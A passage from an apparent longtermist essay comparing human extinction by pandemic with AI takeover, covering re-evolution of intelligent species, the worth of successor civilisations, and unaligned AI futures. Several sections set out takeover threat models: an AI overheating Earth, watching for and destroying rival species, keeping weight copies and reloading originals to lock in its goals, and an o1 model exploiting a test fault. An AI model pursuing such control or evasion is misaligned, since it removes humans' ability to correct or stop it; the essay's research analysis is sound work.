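However, the readers would not know any human language and might not share many of our concepts. Wiblin compared the problem to attempts to warn people who might find buried nuclear waste thousands of years from now. One proposed text says that the place is not one of honour and that nothing valued is there. Wiblin thought anyone who read it would assume the site was religious and start digging.

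Christiano replied that a warning sign gives readers very little to work with, whereas this message could run to a hundred million words. It might cover 10,000 concepts, each with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempts at a definition. He argued that readers would put a lot of effort into deciphering it because it would be the most interesting academic project in the world. His argument is convincing for trees and steam engines, which readers could compare with real objects, but less so for advice about institutions or AI, which is the part most likely to save them. Christiano admitted that when people succeed at communicating without a shared language, it may be because they have so much else in common.

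In his original post, Christiano roughly estimated that spending $10 million on the project could make extinctions not caused by AI about 1/300 less bad. In the interview, Wiblin recalled that the message was supposed to raise the later species' chance of survival by one percentage point. The two figures are consistent if the message has about a one-in-three chance of being found and understood. For example, there might be a 50% chance that a later species evolves and a two-in-three chance that it finds and understands the message (0.5 × 0.67 × 0.01 ≈ 1/300).

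The one percentage point is the weakest number, because nobody has evidence about how much such advice would help. After talking to people about storage and landmarks, Christiano also told Wiblin and Harris that $100 million was a more realistic cost. If the chance of a non-AI extinction this century is 1%, the project would do as much good as reducing that chance by about 0.003 percentage points. Christiano thought any workable way of reducing the risk from AI would probably be a better use of the money.

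Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, propose burying the main archive near one of the Moon's poles. The Moon's surface changes much more slowly than Earth's, and a large geometric figure made of small craters or trenches could show where to look. They expect a non-human civilisation in roughly 100 million years, which is longer than most existing archives would last. The Rosetta disk, a metal plate engraved with tiny text, should last about 10,000 years on Earth. Data written by laser inside quartz glass might last billions of years, but at the time of the paper engineers had recorded only a short text this way.

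They also want the later species to recreate us and our culture, so the archive would contain human DNA and records of how people live and raise children. In exchange, the species would learn how we died out, perhaps from a news feed that kept recording until the end. Nobody could enforce this bargain, and the later species could use the information and leave us extinct.

Harling doubted that a civilisation able to recreate humans would still need our warnings, since it would already have survived most of the dangers. It could read the archive long before it could recreate anyone, but it would first have to reach the Moon. Humans built nuclear weapons 24 years before they landed there, so a warning about nuclear war might come too late, but one about AI could still be in time. A species too poor to build a Moon rocket would see the figure through telescopes but could never read the message.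 Turchin and Denkenberger therefore suggest also leaving smaller copies on Earth, in the oldest and most stable parts of the continents.

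## Would a later species' future be worth as much as ours?

A later species could survive its own inventions and spread through the galaxy, but fill it with things we would consider worthless. The relative value *r* is the worth of its future as a fraction of ours, assuming that both civilisations reach a long and secure future. An *r* of 1 means that its future would be as good as ours, while a negative *r* means that it would be better if nobody replaced us.

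One of Harling's readers imagined two people, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks a later species would do things as valuable as humans would, and Bob thinks those things would be only 10% as valuable. They could agree on every fact about evolution and still disagree about how much worse it is to destroy all intelligent life than to destroy only humans. Harling conceded that if a later species is unlikely to do morally valuable things, the fate of other animals matters less.

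Christiano told Wiblin and Harris that he would be "pretty happy if the lizards take our place", though he expected them to want very different things and build a very different world. He would rather let them take over than run a significant risk of extinction with nothing to follow. He did not say how large a risk he had in mind. If it was 20%, the gamble would keep 80% of the expected value of our future, so preferring a certain handover would mean valuing the lizards' future at more than 80% of ours (*r* > 0.8).

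The forum contributor who calculated the 0.05% chance of failure saw no prior reason to expect a later species to have worse values than ours. The one who put the chance of re-evolution at about 80% moderately preferred human control, because future humans would probably have values more like ours.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also prefer a human future. They argue that advanced civilisations will have the tools to shape the world as they like, so their preferences matter enormously. The values we would hold after long reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of human brains, and our descendants are more likely to share them than another species is. Several readers of a draft disagreed because they expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specifically human.

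### Would another species reach the same moral conclusions?

Moral realists believe that moral questions have correct answers, whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, a later species might discover these answers much as it would discover the prime numbers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to reflect better than we do because they will be more intelligent, know more about the world and have longer to think. An old civilisation of any species could have the same advantages.

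But realism doesn't guarantee a high *r*, because the species would also have to care about the answers. People often know what is right and do something else, and a species could work out that suffering is bad without being moved to prevent it.

Anti-realists think there are no such answers to find, so a species can only refine the values it starts with. Christiano is an anti-realist, and he told Wiblin and Harris that he did not expect different processes of reflection to end in the same place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list some of his reasons for thinking that a rebuilt human civilisation would recover most of what a collapse had destroyed, and these help explain why he is still so relaxed about the lizards. He is willing to discard preferences peculiar to him, and he cares directly about what others would want after reflection. Someone who extends this attitude to lizards can value their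 civilisation highly without expecting to agree with it. An anti-realist who cares only about what humans would conclude should put *r* much lower.

There are so many possible goals that a species with alien values would be far more likely to pursue things we are indifferent to than the opposite of what we want. That would put *r* near zero. The main danger would then be side effects, such as the animal suffering in factory farms, which people built because they like meat.

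### What would it inherit from its ancestors?

Evolution would shape a later species' goals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that human altruism began in small groups of relatives, where helping others often spread the helper's own genes, so people who simply enjoyed helping did better. Apes, elephants and crows also raise their young and live with others they know, so evolution may have given them some of the same feelings. Another of Harling's readers thought that a civilisation descended from cats would share our basic drives, including love of offspring, though it would love kittens instead of children.

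The requirements of civilisation would narrow the range of values further, because knowledge builds up only if the young spend years learning from others, and large projects need cooperation between unrelated individuals. Most lizards abandon their eggs, but any descendants that smelted metal would probably have become attentive parents and teachers.

Cooperation alone does not produce anything like our morality. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive bees, which cooperate extremely well. He thought unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

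Love of family and loyalty to allies may also be the wrong traits to look for. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that animals, or conscious machines made as tools, could vastly outnumber the powerful members of an advanced civilisation. The value of that civilisation's future would then depend mostly on how it treated beings that could offer it nothing in return. Humans have not treated such beings well so far, and nobody knows whether another social species would do better.

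### Are human values unusually good?

Our present values might be a lucky accident. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw on an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that social progress is going unusually well by historical standards. Because nobody understands why, we can't be confident that such progress would start again after a global catastrophe. They were discussing human survivors, and the worry is stronger for a species with different brains and no memory of our history.

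However, people in most periods have thought their own values obviously correct, so our good opinion of present values is weak evidence that they are right. The human record is also mixed. A critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and partly to animals, but also pointed to factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries and evidence that humans are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate.

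Wiblin suggested to Christiano that humans are one of a pool of possible civilisations, and that nobody can say whether we are better or worse than the lizards would be. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a general version of this idea the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, humanity's future in space has about the same expected value as any other spacefaring civilisation's.

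This is a sensible starting point if the standard of value is independent of humans. If the standard is what humans would approve of after reflection, we are not a random draw from the pool, because the same history produced both us and the standard, though another intelligent species could make the same argument for itself.

Anyone unsure about these questions should give *r* a middling value. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the values of reflective species converge, making *r* 1, a 50% chance that they overlap enough to make *r* one half, and a 20% chance that *r* is zero. The average is 0.55. These weights are illustrative, but an average near 1 or zero would require much more confidence than the evidence supports.

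### What if our own future would be a mixture?

A human future would probably contain some bad along with the good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up the good and the bad in each civilisation's future and assume that another species' future would have a lower ratio of good to bad. The table applies their formula to two futures of equal size, meaning the same total of good plus bad.

| Later species' ratio of good to bad | *r* if the human ratio is 4 to 1 | *r* if the human ratio is 99 to 1 |
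|---|---|---|
| Half of ours | 56% | 98% |
| A quarter of ours | 0% | 94% |
| An eighth of ours | −56% | 87% |

If a human future contained 4 units of good and 1 of bad, its net value would be 3. A later species with a quarter of that ratio of good to bad would produce 2.5 units of each, for a net value of 0. So someone who expects a human future to be only moderately good has more reason to fear a successor with slightly worse values than someone who expects it to be almost wholly good.

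The critic gave a reason to take the negative figures seriously. Many people think a really good future needs several things together, such as happiness, knowledge, freedom and real relationships, but intense pain is bad whether or not they are present. A civilisation that lacked one of these things might therefore create little value while still causing a great deal of suffering.

### When would another civilisation be bad news?

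On suffering-focused views, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk*, Tomasik (2013) had mixed feelings about efforts to prevent extinction because survival could lead to the colonisation of space. Colonisation could multiply suffering whichever species carried it out. For someone with this view, it might be a benefit if an AI prevented a later species from evolving, leaving aside what the AI did afterwards.

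Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw a different lesson by imagining Ana, who thinks human expansion into space would do more harm than good. She might see some benefit in human extinction if space then stayed empty. But if another species would expand instead and treat its victims worse, she has a reason to want humans to survive.

The critic calculated how much more suffering the other species would have to cause than we would for our survival to be the lesser evil. If the chance that another civilisation expands after our extinction is 50%, that civilisation would have to cause more than twice as much. At 25%, it would have to cause more than four times as much. The critic doubted that the evidence supports such a large difference, especially since a civilisation that starts later can reach less of space. The critic also argued strongly against anyone trying to make extinction more likely, partly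 because people with different values ought to cooperate.

### Can anything replace humanity?

The idea of replacement depends on a view about the value of new lives. In *A good exit*, Handfield calls a theory "optimistic" if it treats additional lives as valuable so long as they go well. On such a theory, happy lizards can make up for the happy humans who never lived. Handfield contrasts this with "indifferent" theories, which tend to treat populations of different people as equal or impossible to compare, and so give us no reason to count the lizards' happiness as compensation.

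Extinction can still be terrible on an indifferent theory because of the people it kills. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that the premature deaths of 7.6 billion people, the world's population at the time, would be a vast harm even if creating happy people had no value. A civilisation that appeared 100 million years later would do nothing for those who had died, so *r* is irrelevant on this view.

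Other people mind the loss of what humans have started. The philosopher James Lenman compared the last generation to a couple who planned to have children and then found they couldn't. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what we do has value for us only because we expect others to come after us and care about similar things. Handfield considers this the strongest kind of reason to prolong our species, but thinks it applies mainly to the last few generations.

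A later species that could read our records might continue some of our work, such as trying to solve open problems in mathematics. It would probably not carry on our religions, and it could not continue anyone's family.

Humanity may also have "final" value, meaning value for its own sake, in addition to the value of future people's welfare. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo discusses theorists who hold this view. A later species might have final value too, but that would not restore ours, just as a new painting does not restore one that has burned.

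Many people hold a mix of these views. If half of what makes extinction bad is the loss of particular people, their projects and humanity itself, then even an ideal successor could make up for only the other half.

### What would the delay cost?

Even a species with perfect values would start millions of years after us, and so could reach fewer galaxies. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, but none further.

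Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the proportion of reachable space lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion. *The Precipice* gives a similar figure, about one part in five billion. Spacecraft slower than light would reach fewer galaxies, but if their speed were constant, they would lose the same proportion each year.

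At that rate, about 2% of the reachable galaxies become unreachable during a delay of 100 million years, and about 9% during one of 500 million years. Harling supposed that the wait would be longer after an asteroid than after a pathogen. The extra wait would therefore lower the value of the later species' future by only about 2%, whereas the disagreement between Alice and Bob changes it tenfold. A 50% chance that the species destroys itself would halve the expected value of its future.

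Delay matters more for a civilisation that never leaves Earth. If the planet will be habitable for another 500 million years, starting 100 million years late uses up a fifth of that time. Ord's limits assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, which he says is not settled. If it does not, a spacefaring species might lose even less by waiting.

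## Would an AI in control stop a new species from evolving?

Re-evolution could make up for part of the loss from a pandemic because nothing would be left on Earth to prevent it. After an AI takeover, the AI would still be there. Harling didn't say how it would stop a later species, but there are three main ways:

- The AI's industry uses so much land, energy and material that complex animals die out as a side effect.
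- The AI leaves animals alone but watches them, and stops any species that is becoming a rival.
- The AI tolerates even an intelligent species but keeps the resources that a large civilisation would need.

### How quickly could its industry make Earth uninhabitable?

An AI could wipe out wildlife without wanting to. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares said that if AIs care nothing for us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The same applies to other animals. For this to happen, the AI would need a goal it could always advance a little further with more energy or material, and it would have to build and repair its own machines.

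Heat from an AI's machines might be enough on its own to stop a new species from evolving. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a power station that emits no carbon dioxide. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight (1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts). In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate that our waste heat adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases we have added, so waste heat barely affects the global climate today.

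But our energy use has grown by about 2% a year since around 1800. If an AI's industry started at today's level and grew at that rate, its heat would match the sunlight Earth absorbs after about 440 years:

ln(6,000) ÷ ln(1.02) ≈ 440

A planet loses heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. Doubling the heat would therefore multiply the temperature by the fourth root of 2, or about 1.19. Earth's average temperature would rise from about 15°C, which is 288 degrees above absolute zero, to about 69°C.

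Most animals would die long before that. Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. At about 6°C of rapid warming, biodiversity might collapse worldwide, as simulations of how species depend on one another suggest. At about 42°C, the air would hold so much water vapour that the planet could gradually lose its oceans to space. The table applies their formula, starting from today's energy use.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until 6°C of warming | Years until 42°C of warming |
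|---|---|---|
| 2% | 320 | 420 |
| 1% | 630 | 840 |
| 0.1% | 6,200 | 8,400 |
| 0.001% | 620,000 | 840,000 |

Even the descendants of chimpanzees might need a few million years to build a civilisation. If the AI's energy use grew by a thousandth of one percent a year, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime, it would still overheat the planet before then. Better efficiency would not help much, because growth of 2% a year would cancel a tenfold cut in the heat from the AI's machines in about 116 years.

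An AI could avoid this warming if it chose to. Balbi and Lingam point out that a technological species can stop growing, shade its planet or move its industry into space. Energy use has stopped growing in five of the ten scenarios they cite for Earth's technology 1,000 years from now. Solar panels on the ground would also cause less warming, because they add heat only by absorbing light that the surface would have reflected. By the same formula, perfectly black panels over the whole planet would warm it by about 27°C, but no plants could grow beneath them, so the animals would starve.

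The AI would also have a reason to keep Earth fairly cool, since computers work less efficiently when hot. If it stopped the warming at 6°C, it might cause a mass extinction but still leave re-evolution possible. Balbi and Lingam note that temperatures changed by about 10°C in a couple of past mass extinctions, and the ancestors of today's mammals, birds and lizards survived those. Heat would therefore prevent re-evolution only if the AI let the warming go much further, or if its machines also took most of the land.

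### Would it keep growing?

The table assumes that growth never stops. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this assumption. Companies want AI that can solve very hard problems, so they train it to keep trying when its first attempts fail. He gives OpenAI's o1 model as an early example. Testers asked it to break into a piece of software, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model found another fault and used it to start the software itself and make it output the answer.

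An easygoing AI might also build a successor that is less easygoing. And an AI with a hundred goals would have a reason to keep seeking energy if more energy could always further just one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes Earth for its resources (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

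The argument about many goals is persuasive but incomplete, because one of the hundred goals might be to preserve wildlife, which the AI would have to weigh against the rest. The o1 model also persisted at its task only until it had the answer, which is different from seeking ever more resources.

Moving into space would not protect Earth for long if the AI's industry kept growing. At a growth rate of 2% a year, it would use the Sun's entire output about 1,500 years from now. To capture that energy, the AI would have to surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson shell. Unless the AI left a gap in the shell, all the light reaching Earth would be infrared, which plants can't live on.

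### How closely would it have to watch?

If the AI's industry instead stays small or moves far away, and many animals survive, the AI could still prevent intelligent life from evolving again by checking on the animals occasionally. It would need satellites or a few robots, some means of killing or containing a species, and a reason to object to rivals.

The AI would have plenty of warning. Our ancestors were making stone tools more than 3 million years ago and farming about 12,000 years ago. The first practical steam engine came only about 230 years before the first nuclear bomb. If the AI looked once every 1,000 years, it would find a species like us while that species was still farming with hand tools. This would take 500,000 inspections over 500 million years, each of which might only require looking for fields from orbit. If the AI looked once every 100,000 years, it could miss an entire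 civilisation like ours, so it would have to act at the first signs of stone tools or campfires.

An AI that wanted to prevent competition would have less reason to kill animals in advance than to kill people. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing humans would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from ever building a competing superintelligence. Lizards, unlike humans, would not try to evade monitoring, so the AI could leave them alone for millions of years and step in only if one of their descendants became dangerous.

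A later species would threaten the AI mainly because it might build an AI of its own. The threat would be smaller than the one we pose, because the first AI might by then have controlled the solar system for 50 million years. But the species would be very easy to stop. The AI could wipe it out with a disease, or let it hunt and farm forever and destroy only its furnaces, to keep it from developing advanced technology. Even this milder policy would be foreclosure, though millions of years of contented farming would have some value.

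### What if it only kept the resources?

An AI might allow another intelligent species to evolve but leave it almost no territory or resources. People protect gorillas in national parks, but nobody plans to give them their own country if they become more intelligent. An AI that treated Earth as a nature reserve might use the other planets and the rest of the galaxy for itself. It would only need to be able to defend what it had taken, which should be easy against a species that evolved millions of years later.

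This would matter greatly to anyone who values re-evolution for its potential to lead to a civilisation spread across the galaxy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, says in *How to Make the Future Better* that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside our solar system. The sunlight that reaches Earth is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and around one part in 10²⁰ of the light from all the stars in the galaxy. A later species confined to Earth could live well for hundreds of millions of years, but it would have lost nearly everything that Harling meant by a "grand future".

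So even if animals survived an AI takeover and a new intelligent species evolved from them, that species could replace what we lost only if the AI let it leave Earth.

### Could an AI stay in control for long enough?

Destroying the oceans would make re-evolution impossible even if the AI broke down the next day. An AI that instead watched for rivals and guarded resources would have to continue until Earth was no longer habitable, and no government has lasted even 10,000 years.

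The most detailed case that an AI could last far longer is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. They conclude that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. William MacAskill summarises their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a world government that wants to preserve a constitution:

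1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives this AI control of the police and the armed forces, which would also consist of AIs and robots.
3. It stores copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in many different places.
4. It reloads the original AI from time to time, to check that the versions in daily use still have the same goal.

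He compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. An AI that had taken over could use the same method to preserve its own goals.

MacAskill also explains why past regimes are a poor guide to how long an AI could stay in control. Human rulers die and can't choose exactly what their successors will value, whereas an AI does not age and could design its successors. Many regimes also fell to rebellions, foreign enemies or new inventions. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and it might eventually discover nearly every possible technology. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

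Copying is very effective against random damage. Suppose an AI keeps 21 copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of being corrupted in any year, and every year restores the corrupted copies to match the majority. The AI loses its original goals only if at least 11 copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance is about 3 in 10¹⁷ a year, or about 1 in 60 million over 500 million years.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A design flaw that every copy shares, or an attack that reaches all of them, could make them all fail, however many there are. If such an event had a one-in-a-billion chance each year, there would be a 39% chance of at least one in 500 million years. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, the AI would have to keep its total risk of failure below about 1 in 5 billion a year. Nobody has tested any machine or institution for long enough to know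 whether this is possible.

Life on Earth is perhaps the closest precedent, and it supports both sides. Cells correct most of the errors they make when copying their genes, and the genetic code has stayed almost the same for more than 3 billion years. But the organisms that use it have changed greatly. An AI's files might survive intact even as the AI gradually came to interpret its goals in new ways, especially in situations its original version had never encountered. Reloading the original would help only if that version could still make sense of the world.

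Conflict is another danger, because several AIs might share control of the world, or copies sent to distant stars might develop different aims and return as enemies. MacAskill thinks AI-enforced treaties could prevent some conflicts if each side could inspect the other's AI closely enough to verify its goals. That would require much better methods for understanding the inner workings of neural networks than people have now.

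However, drift and conflict do not necessarily help a later species. If one AI overthrew another, the winner would still control Earth and have much the same reasons to prevent competition. The species would benefit only if the winner was tolerant, or if the fighting destroyed all the AIs and left enough animals alive. Tolerance would also have to last, because a species that reached the industrial age during a friendly period could still die out if the AI became hostile before the species could defend itself.

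If every AI did eventually break down, intelligent life might still have time to evolve again, even after a long delay. Suppose an AI held back the descendants of lizards for the first 100 million of Earth's remaining 500 million years. Even if they made no progress in that time, their chance of producing a technological species would fall only from 61% to about 56%.

### An AI that could not maintain itself

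An AI could kill everyone before it was able to keep itself running without them. Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. The most advanced chip-making machines have more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. Without staff, most power stations would shut down within days or weeks. Some solar panels would keep working for decades, but the computers they powered would wear out, and nobody would replace them.

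If an AI released a pathogen at that stage, the aftermath would be much the same as that of any other pandemic. Other animals would survive if they were not susceptible to the pathogen, and the machines would rust. AI would have caused the extinction, but this would not be an AI takeover as meant here, because the AI would not gain lasting control.

An AI that planned well and wanted to keep pursuing its goals would wait until robots could run the whole supply chain before killing everyone. Human extinction without lasting AI control is more likely if the AI plans badly, does not care whether it survives, or is following orders from someone who wants to kill everyone. These cases seem less likely as AI becomes more capable, except perhaps the last, because people who use AI to design a weapon don't need the AI to outlive them.

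### An AI that left Earth

An AI would have little reason to ignore the resources nearest Earth, even though almost all resources lie farther away. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum post from January 2025, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light years of Earth. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light years away. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would probably start with the Sun, and might take it apart for its matter.

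An AI could also send some copies of itself to other stars and keep others on Earth, so a later species would be free of its control only if every copy left or the remaining ones took no interest in Earth. MacAskill thinks an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, though whether that civilisation would be valuable is a separate question. If it had already claimed the nearby stars, the later species might have Earth to itself but be unable to expand beyond it.

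### An AI that spared the animals

The most promising exception is an AI that leaves Earth habitable because doing so takes very little of its resources. Yudkowsky calculates that an AI collecting the Sun's energy with a Dyson shell would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of that energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, because Earth covers that fraction of the sky as seen from the Sun. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion was $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth does not make him likely to give $77 to any particular person who would like it, and that an AI would likewise leave the gap only if it wanted to.

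Some people reply that humans could trade with the AI for sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that trade doesn't protect anyone whose land is worth more to the other side than their work. Horses could work too, but once people had cars, many horses were no longer worth the cost of feeding. Wild animals would be in an even weaker position, since they could not offer the AI anything in exchange.

So the small amount of resources needed to spare life on Earth matters only if the AI cares at least slightly about that life, and people disagree sharply about how likely that is. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving all of alignment. A commenter under the same post was less pessimistic, putting the chance that an AI takeover would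 involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%, and asked how many more resources an AI would gain by killing people.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, gives a reason to expect some concern. Language models learn from human writing, which might leave them with weak versions of human values. The post compares this to how humans would probably feel about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We might never let them run the world, but most of us would not want them to die out. Human writing also contains a lot of affection for wild animals, and some of that might carry over too.

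While an AI's factories were all on Earth, leaving most of the land alone would mean giving up a large share of its resources, unlike leaving a gap in a Dyson shell later. A patient AI might still accept this. If sparing Earth slowed its early growth by ten years, it would lose only about two billionths of what it could eventually reach, because few galaxies would pass out of range in that time. An AI competing with other AIs could not accept such a delay.

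Even an AI that cared slightly about other creatures might not let intelligent life evolve again. If it cared about humans as well as animals, it would probably keep some humans alive, so humans would not go extinct. If it killed every human but spared the animals, it most likely saw humans as a threat. It would then have the same reason to act against any later species that became equally dangerous.

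The exception would be an AI that killed us early, while we could still have switched it off, and then became too powerful for anyone to threaten. Such an AI might let a later species develop, perhaps out of curiosity. This is possible, but the AI would have to be willing to kill humanity when it was vulnerable and still be generous enough to tolerate a new species once it was safe.

### An AI that brought people back

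A generous or curious AI could bring back intelligent life without waiting for evolution. It could keep records of human DNA and culture and recreate people once it had secured its position, or it could breed another species for intelligence. It might do this for research, or because the values it learned from us included some wish for humans to exist.

How much of the loss this would recover depends on what the AI gave the new humans. A few people in a laboratory would recover almost none of it, and their lives might be miserable. But if the AI controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars and gave the new humans a ten-thousandth of it, they would have 10 million stars. That is a tiny share of what we might have had, but far more than any later species could find on Earth. Humanity could then be better off after an AI takeover than after a pandemic that killed everyone, since any intelligent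 life that evolved after the pandemic would be another species.

All these exceptions are possible, but most of them require an AI that is weak or kind in one particular respect. Let *f* be the probability that an AI takeover that kills everyone also prevents intelligent life from evolving again. Around 90% seems reasonable if the AI has lasting control, though no data support that figure. If the later species would otherwise have the same prospects as after a pandemic, the advantage of the pandemic falls from *pqr* to *f* × *pqr*, a drop of only a tenth when *f* is 90%. Doubts about whether intelligence would evolve again, and about what its future would be worth, reduce the advantage far more.

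### Could a human regime do the same?

Any of this could happen without an AI takeover, as Harling accepted when he mentioned permanent totalitarian regimes. One of his readers replied that such a regime might seem pleasant to everyone in it. People could decide to let nature run its course and stay on Earth permanently as its caretakers. They might let new intelligent species evolve, or even help them to, and still refuse to let anyone leave Earth.

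Human rulers could stay in power as long as an AI could by using the methods MacAskill describes. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Later rulers might not need the police, because they could design citizens who would never want to rebel. Such a regime could guard its territory against new species for the same reasons as an AI. It could also use up the materials needed to leave Earth, and a later species would then be stuck here too, at least until geological processes replaced those materials.

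MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-term future will be, and he attributes most of that third to things other than human extinction or AI takeover. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a similar shift among longtermists over the past few years, towards AI risks that would not kill everyone. She suggests the shift may partly reflect better prospects for alignment, fast progress in AI and worries about the US government, but also social influences within the movement.

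A human regime could even prevent intelligent life from evolving again after its own people had died. Suppose a world government builds a network of self-repairing robots to stop anyone from developing engineered diseases or unauthorised AI, but a pandemic kills every human anyway. The robots are still doing what their makers asked, and have not taken over from anyone. If their orders cover any species that builds a laboratory, they might still be enforcing those orders 50 million years later, when the descendants of some monkey or crow build their first laboratory.

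## Could the AI itself, or life elsewhere, make up for the loss?

If a pandemic killed everyone, another intelligent species would have only a chance of evolving. After an AI takeover, an intelligence would already be in control, so no new species would need 100 million years to evolve and then rediscover electricity. Anyone who accepts the argument's first premise, that the future of intelligent life matters whoever lives it, needs a reason not to count the AI's future.

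Let *a* be the expected value of the AI's own future as a fraction of the value of a secure human one. If *p* and *q* are both 50% and *r* is 0.55, the pandemic leaves an expected 14% or so of the value of a secure human future. If the AI lets no other civilisation arise, takeover is then worse than the pandemic only if *a* is below 14%.

Leaving *a* out of a calculation can change the result a lot. In a forum discussion, MacAskill described a hypothetical person who put the risk of AI takeover at 90% and thought that other problems would halve the value of the future. He calculated that the future would then be worth 5% of its potential, half of the 10% chance of avoiding takeover. If the AI's future were worth a quarter of that potential, the answer would be 27.5%. His book *What We Owe The Future* discusses AI takeover in its chapter on the lock-in of values rather than its chapter on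 extinction, because civilisation would continue under new control.

### What would a random AI do with the universe?

In the 2019 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Christiano said he would treat a future run by "some random AI" as about half as bad as extinction. He thought a clever AI would pursue its own aims, and that the result would be between a barren universe and the best possible one, probably not very close to either.

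That makes *a* about 50%, but intelligent life could evolve again after a pandemic, and Christiano was fairly optimistic about the lizards. If they had a 60% chance of reaching space and their future was worth 80% as much as ours, they would preserve 48% of the value, before allowing for the risk that they destroy themselves. Someone with these views has little reason to prefer the pandemic.

In a 2018 post on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano guessed that the AI's own flourishing would recover 25% of what we lose by failing to align it. He said more thought could move the figure down to zero or above 90%. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI, which means its future must be worth at least 90% of ours.

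Christiano used a thought experiment to defend the idea that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. People simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then give that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap planets and all avoid the 10% risk. A selfish civilisation could cheat by keeping its own planet and accepting someone else's, so the simulators would first test whether the simulated civilisation would make the same offer. Christiano admitted that the argument was crazy and the method hopelessly impractical. He wanted only to show that good successors are possible, so the question of which AIs would qualify remains open.

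We can learn little from the thought experiment about the AI that companies build, because a simulated civilisation would have evolved. It would be much like a later species, except that it would live in a computer. Christiano warned against assuming that AIs would be like our children, spreading through space and making their own strange art. He thought it was just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo filling the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit.

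Christiano also separated the question of whether an AI can suffer or flourish, so that we ought to treat it well, from the question of whether it would do anything good with the universe. People easily confuse the two, but the second matters far more for the long-run future. A person can deserve kindness and still be a terrible choice for dictator. Christiano worried that companies would learn to build AIs that seem sympathetic, making anyone who objected to handing them power look like a monster.

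### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Matthew Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he points out that an asteroid might leave no civilisation at all, whereas an AI that wiped us out would probably build one across the cosmos. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being or satisfied preferences. He argues that they have no special attachment to human preferences, so they should not automatically mind if other preferences prevail.

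Strange goals would not necessarily make the AI's future worthless either. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious AIs that enjoy making paperclips. He sees no great moral difference between wanting a paperclip and wanting a luxury watch, and the satisfaction might be worth something in both cases.

This depends on whether the AIs would be conscious. Barnett thinks they probably would be, for two reasons:

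- Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm more than 530 million years ago. If so, it is unlikely to be a rare accident.
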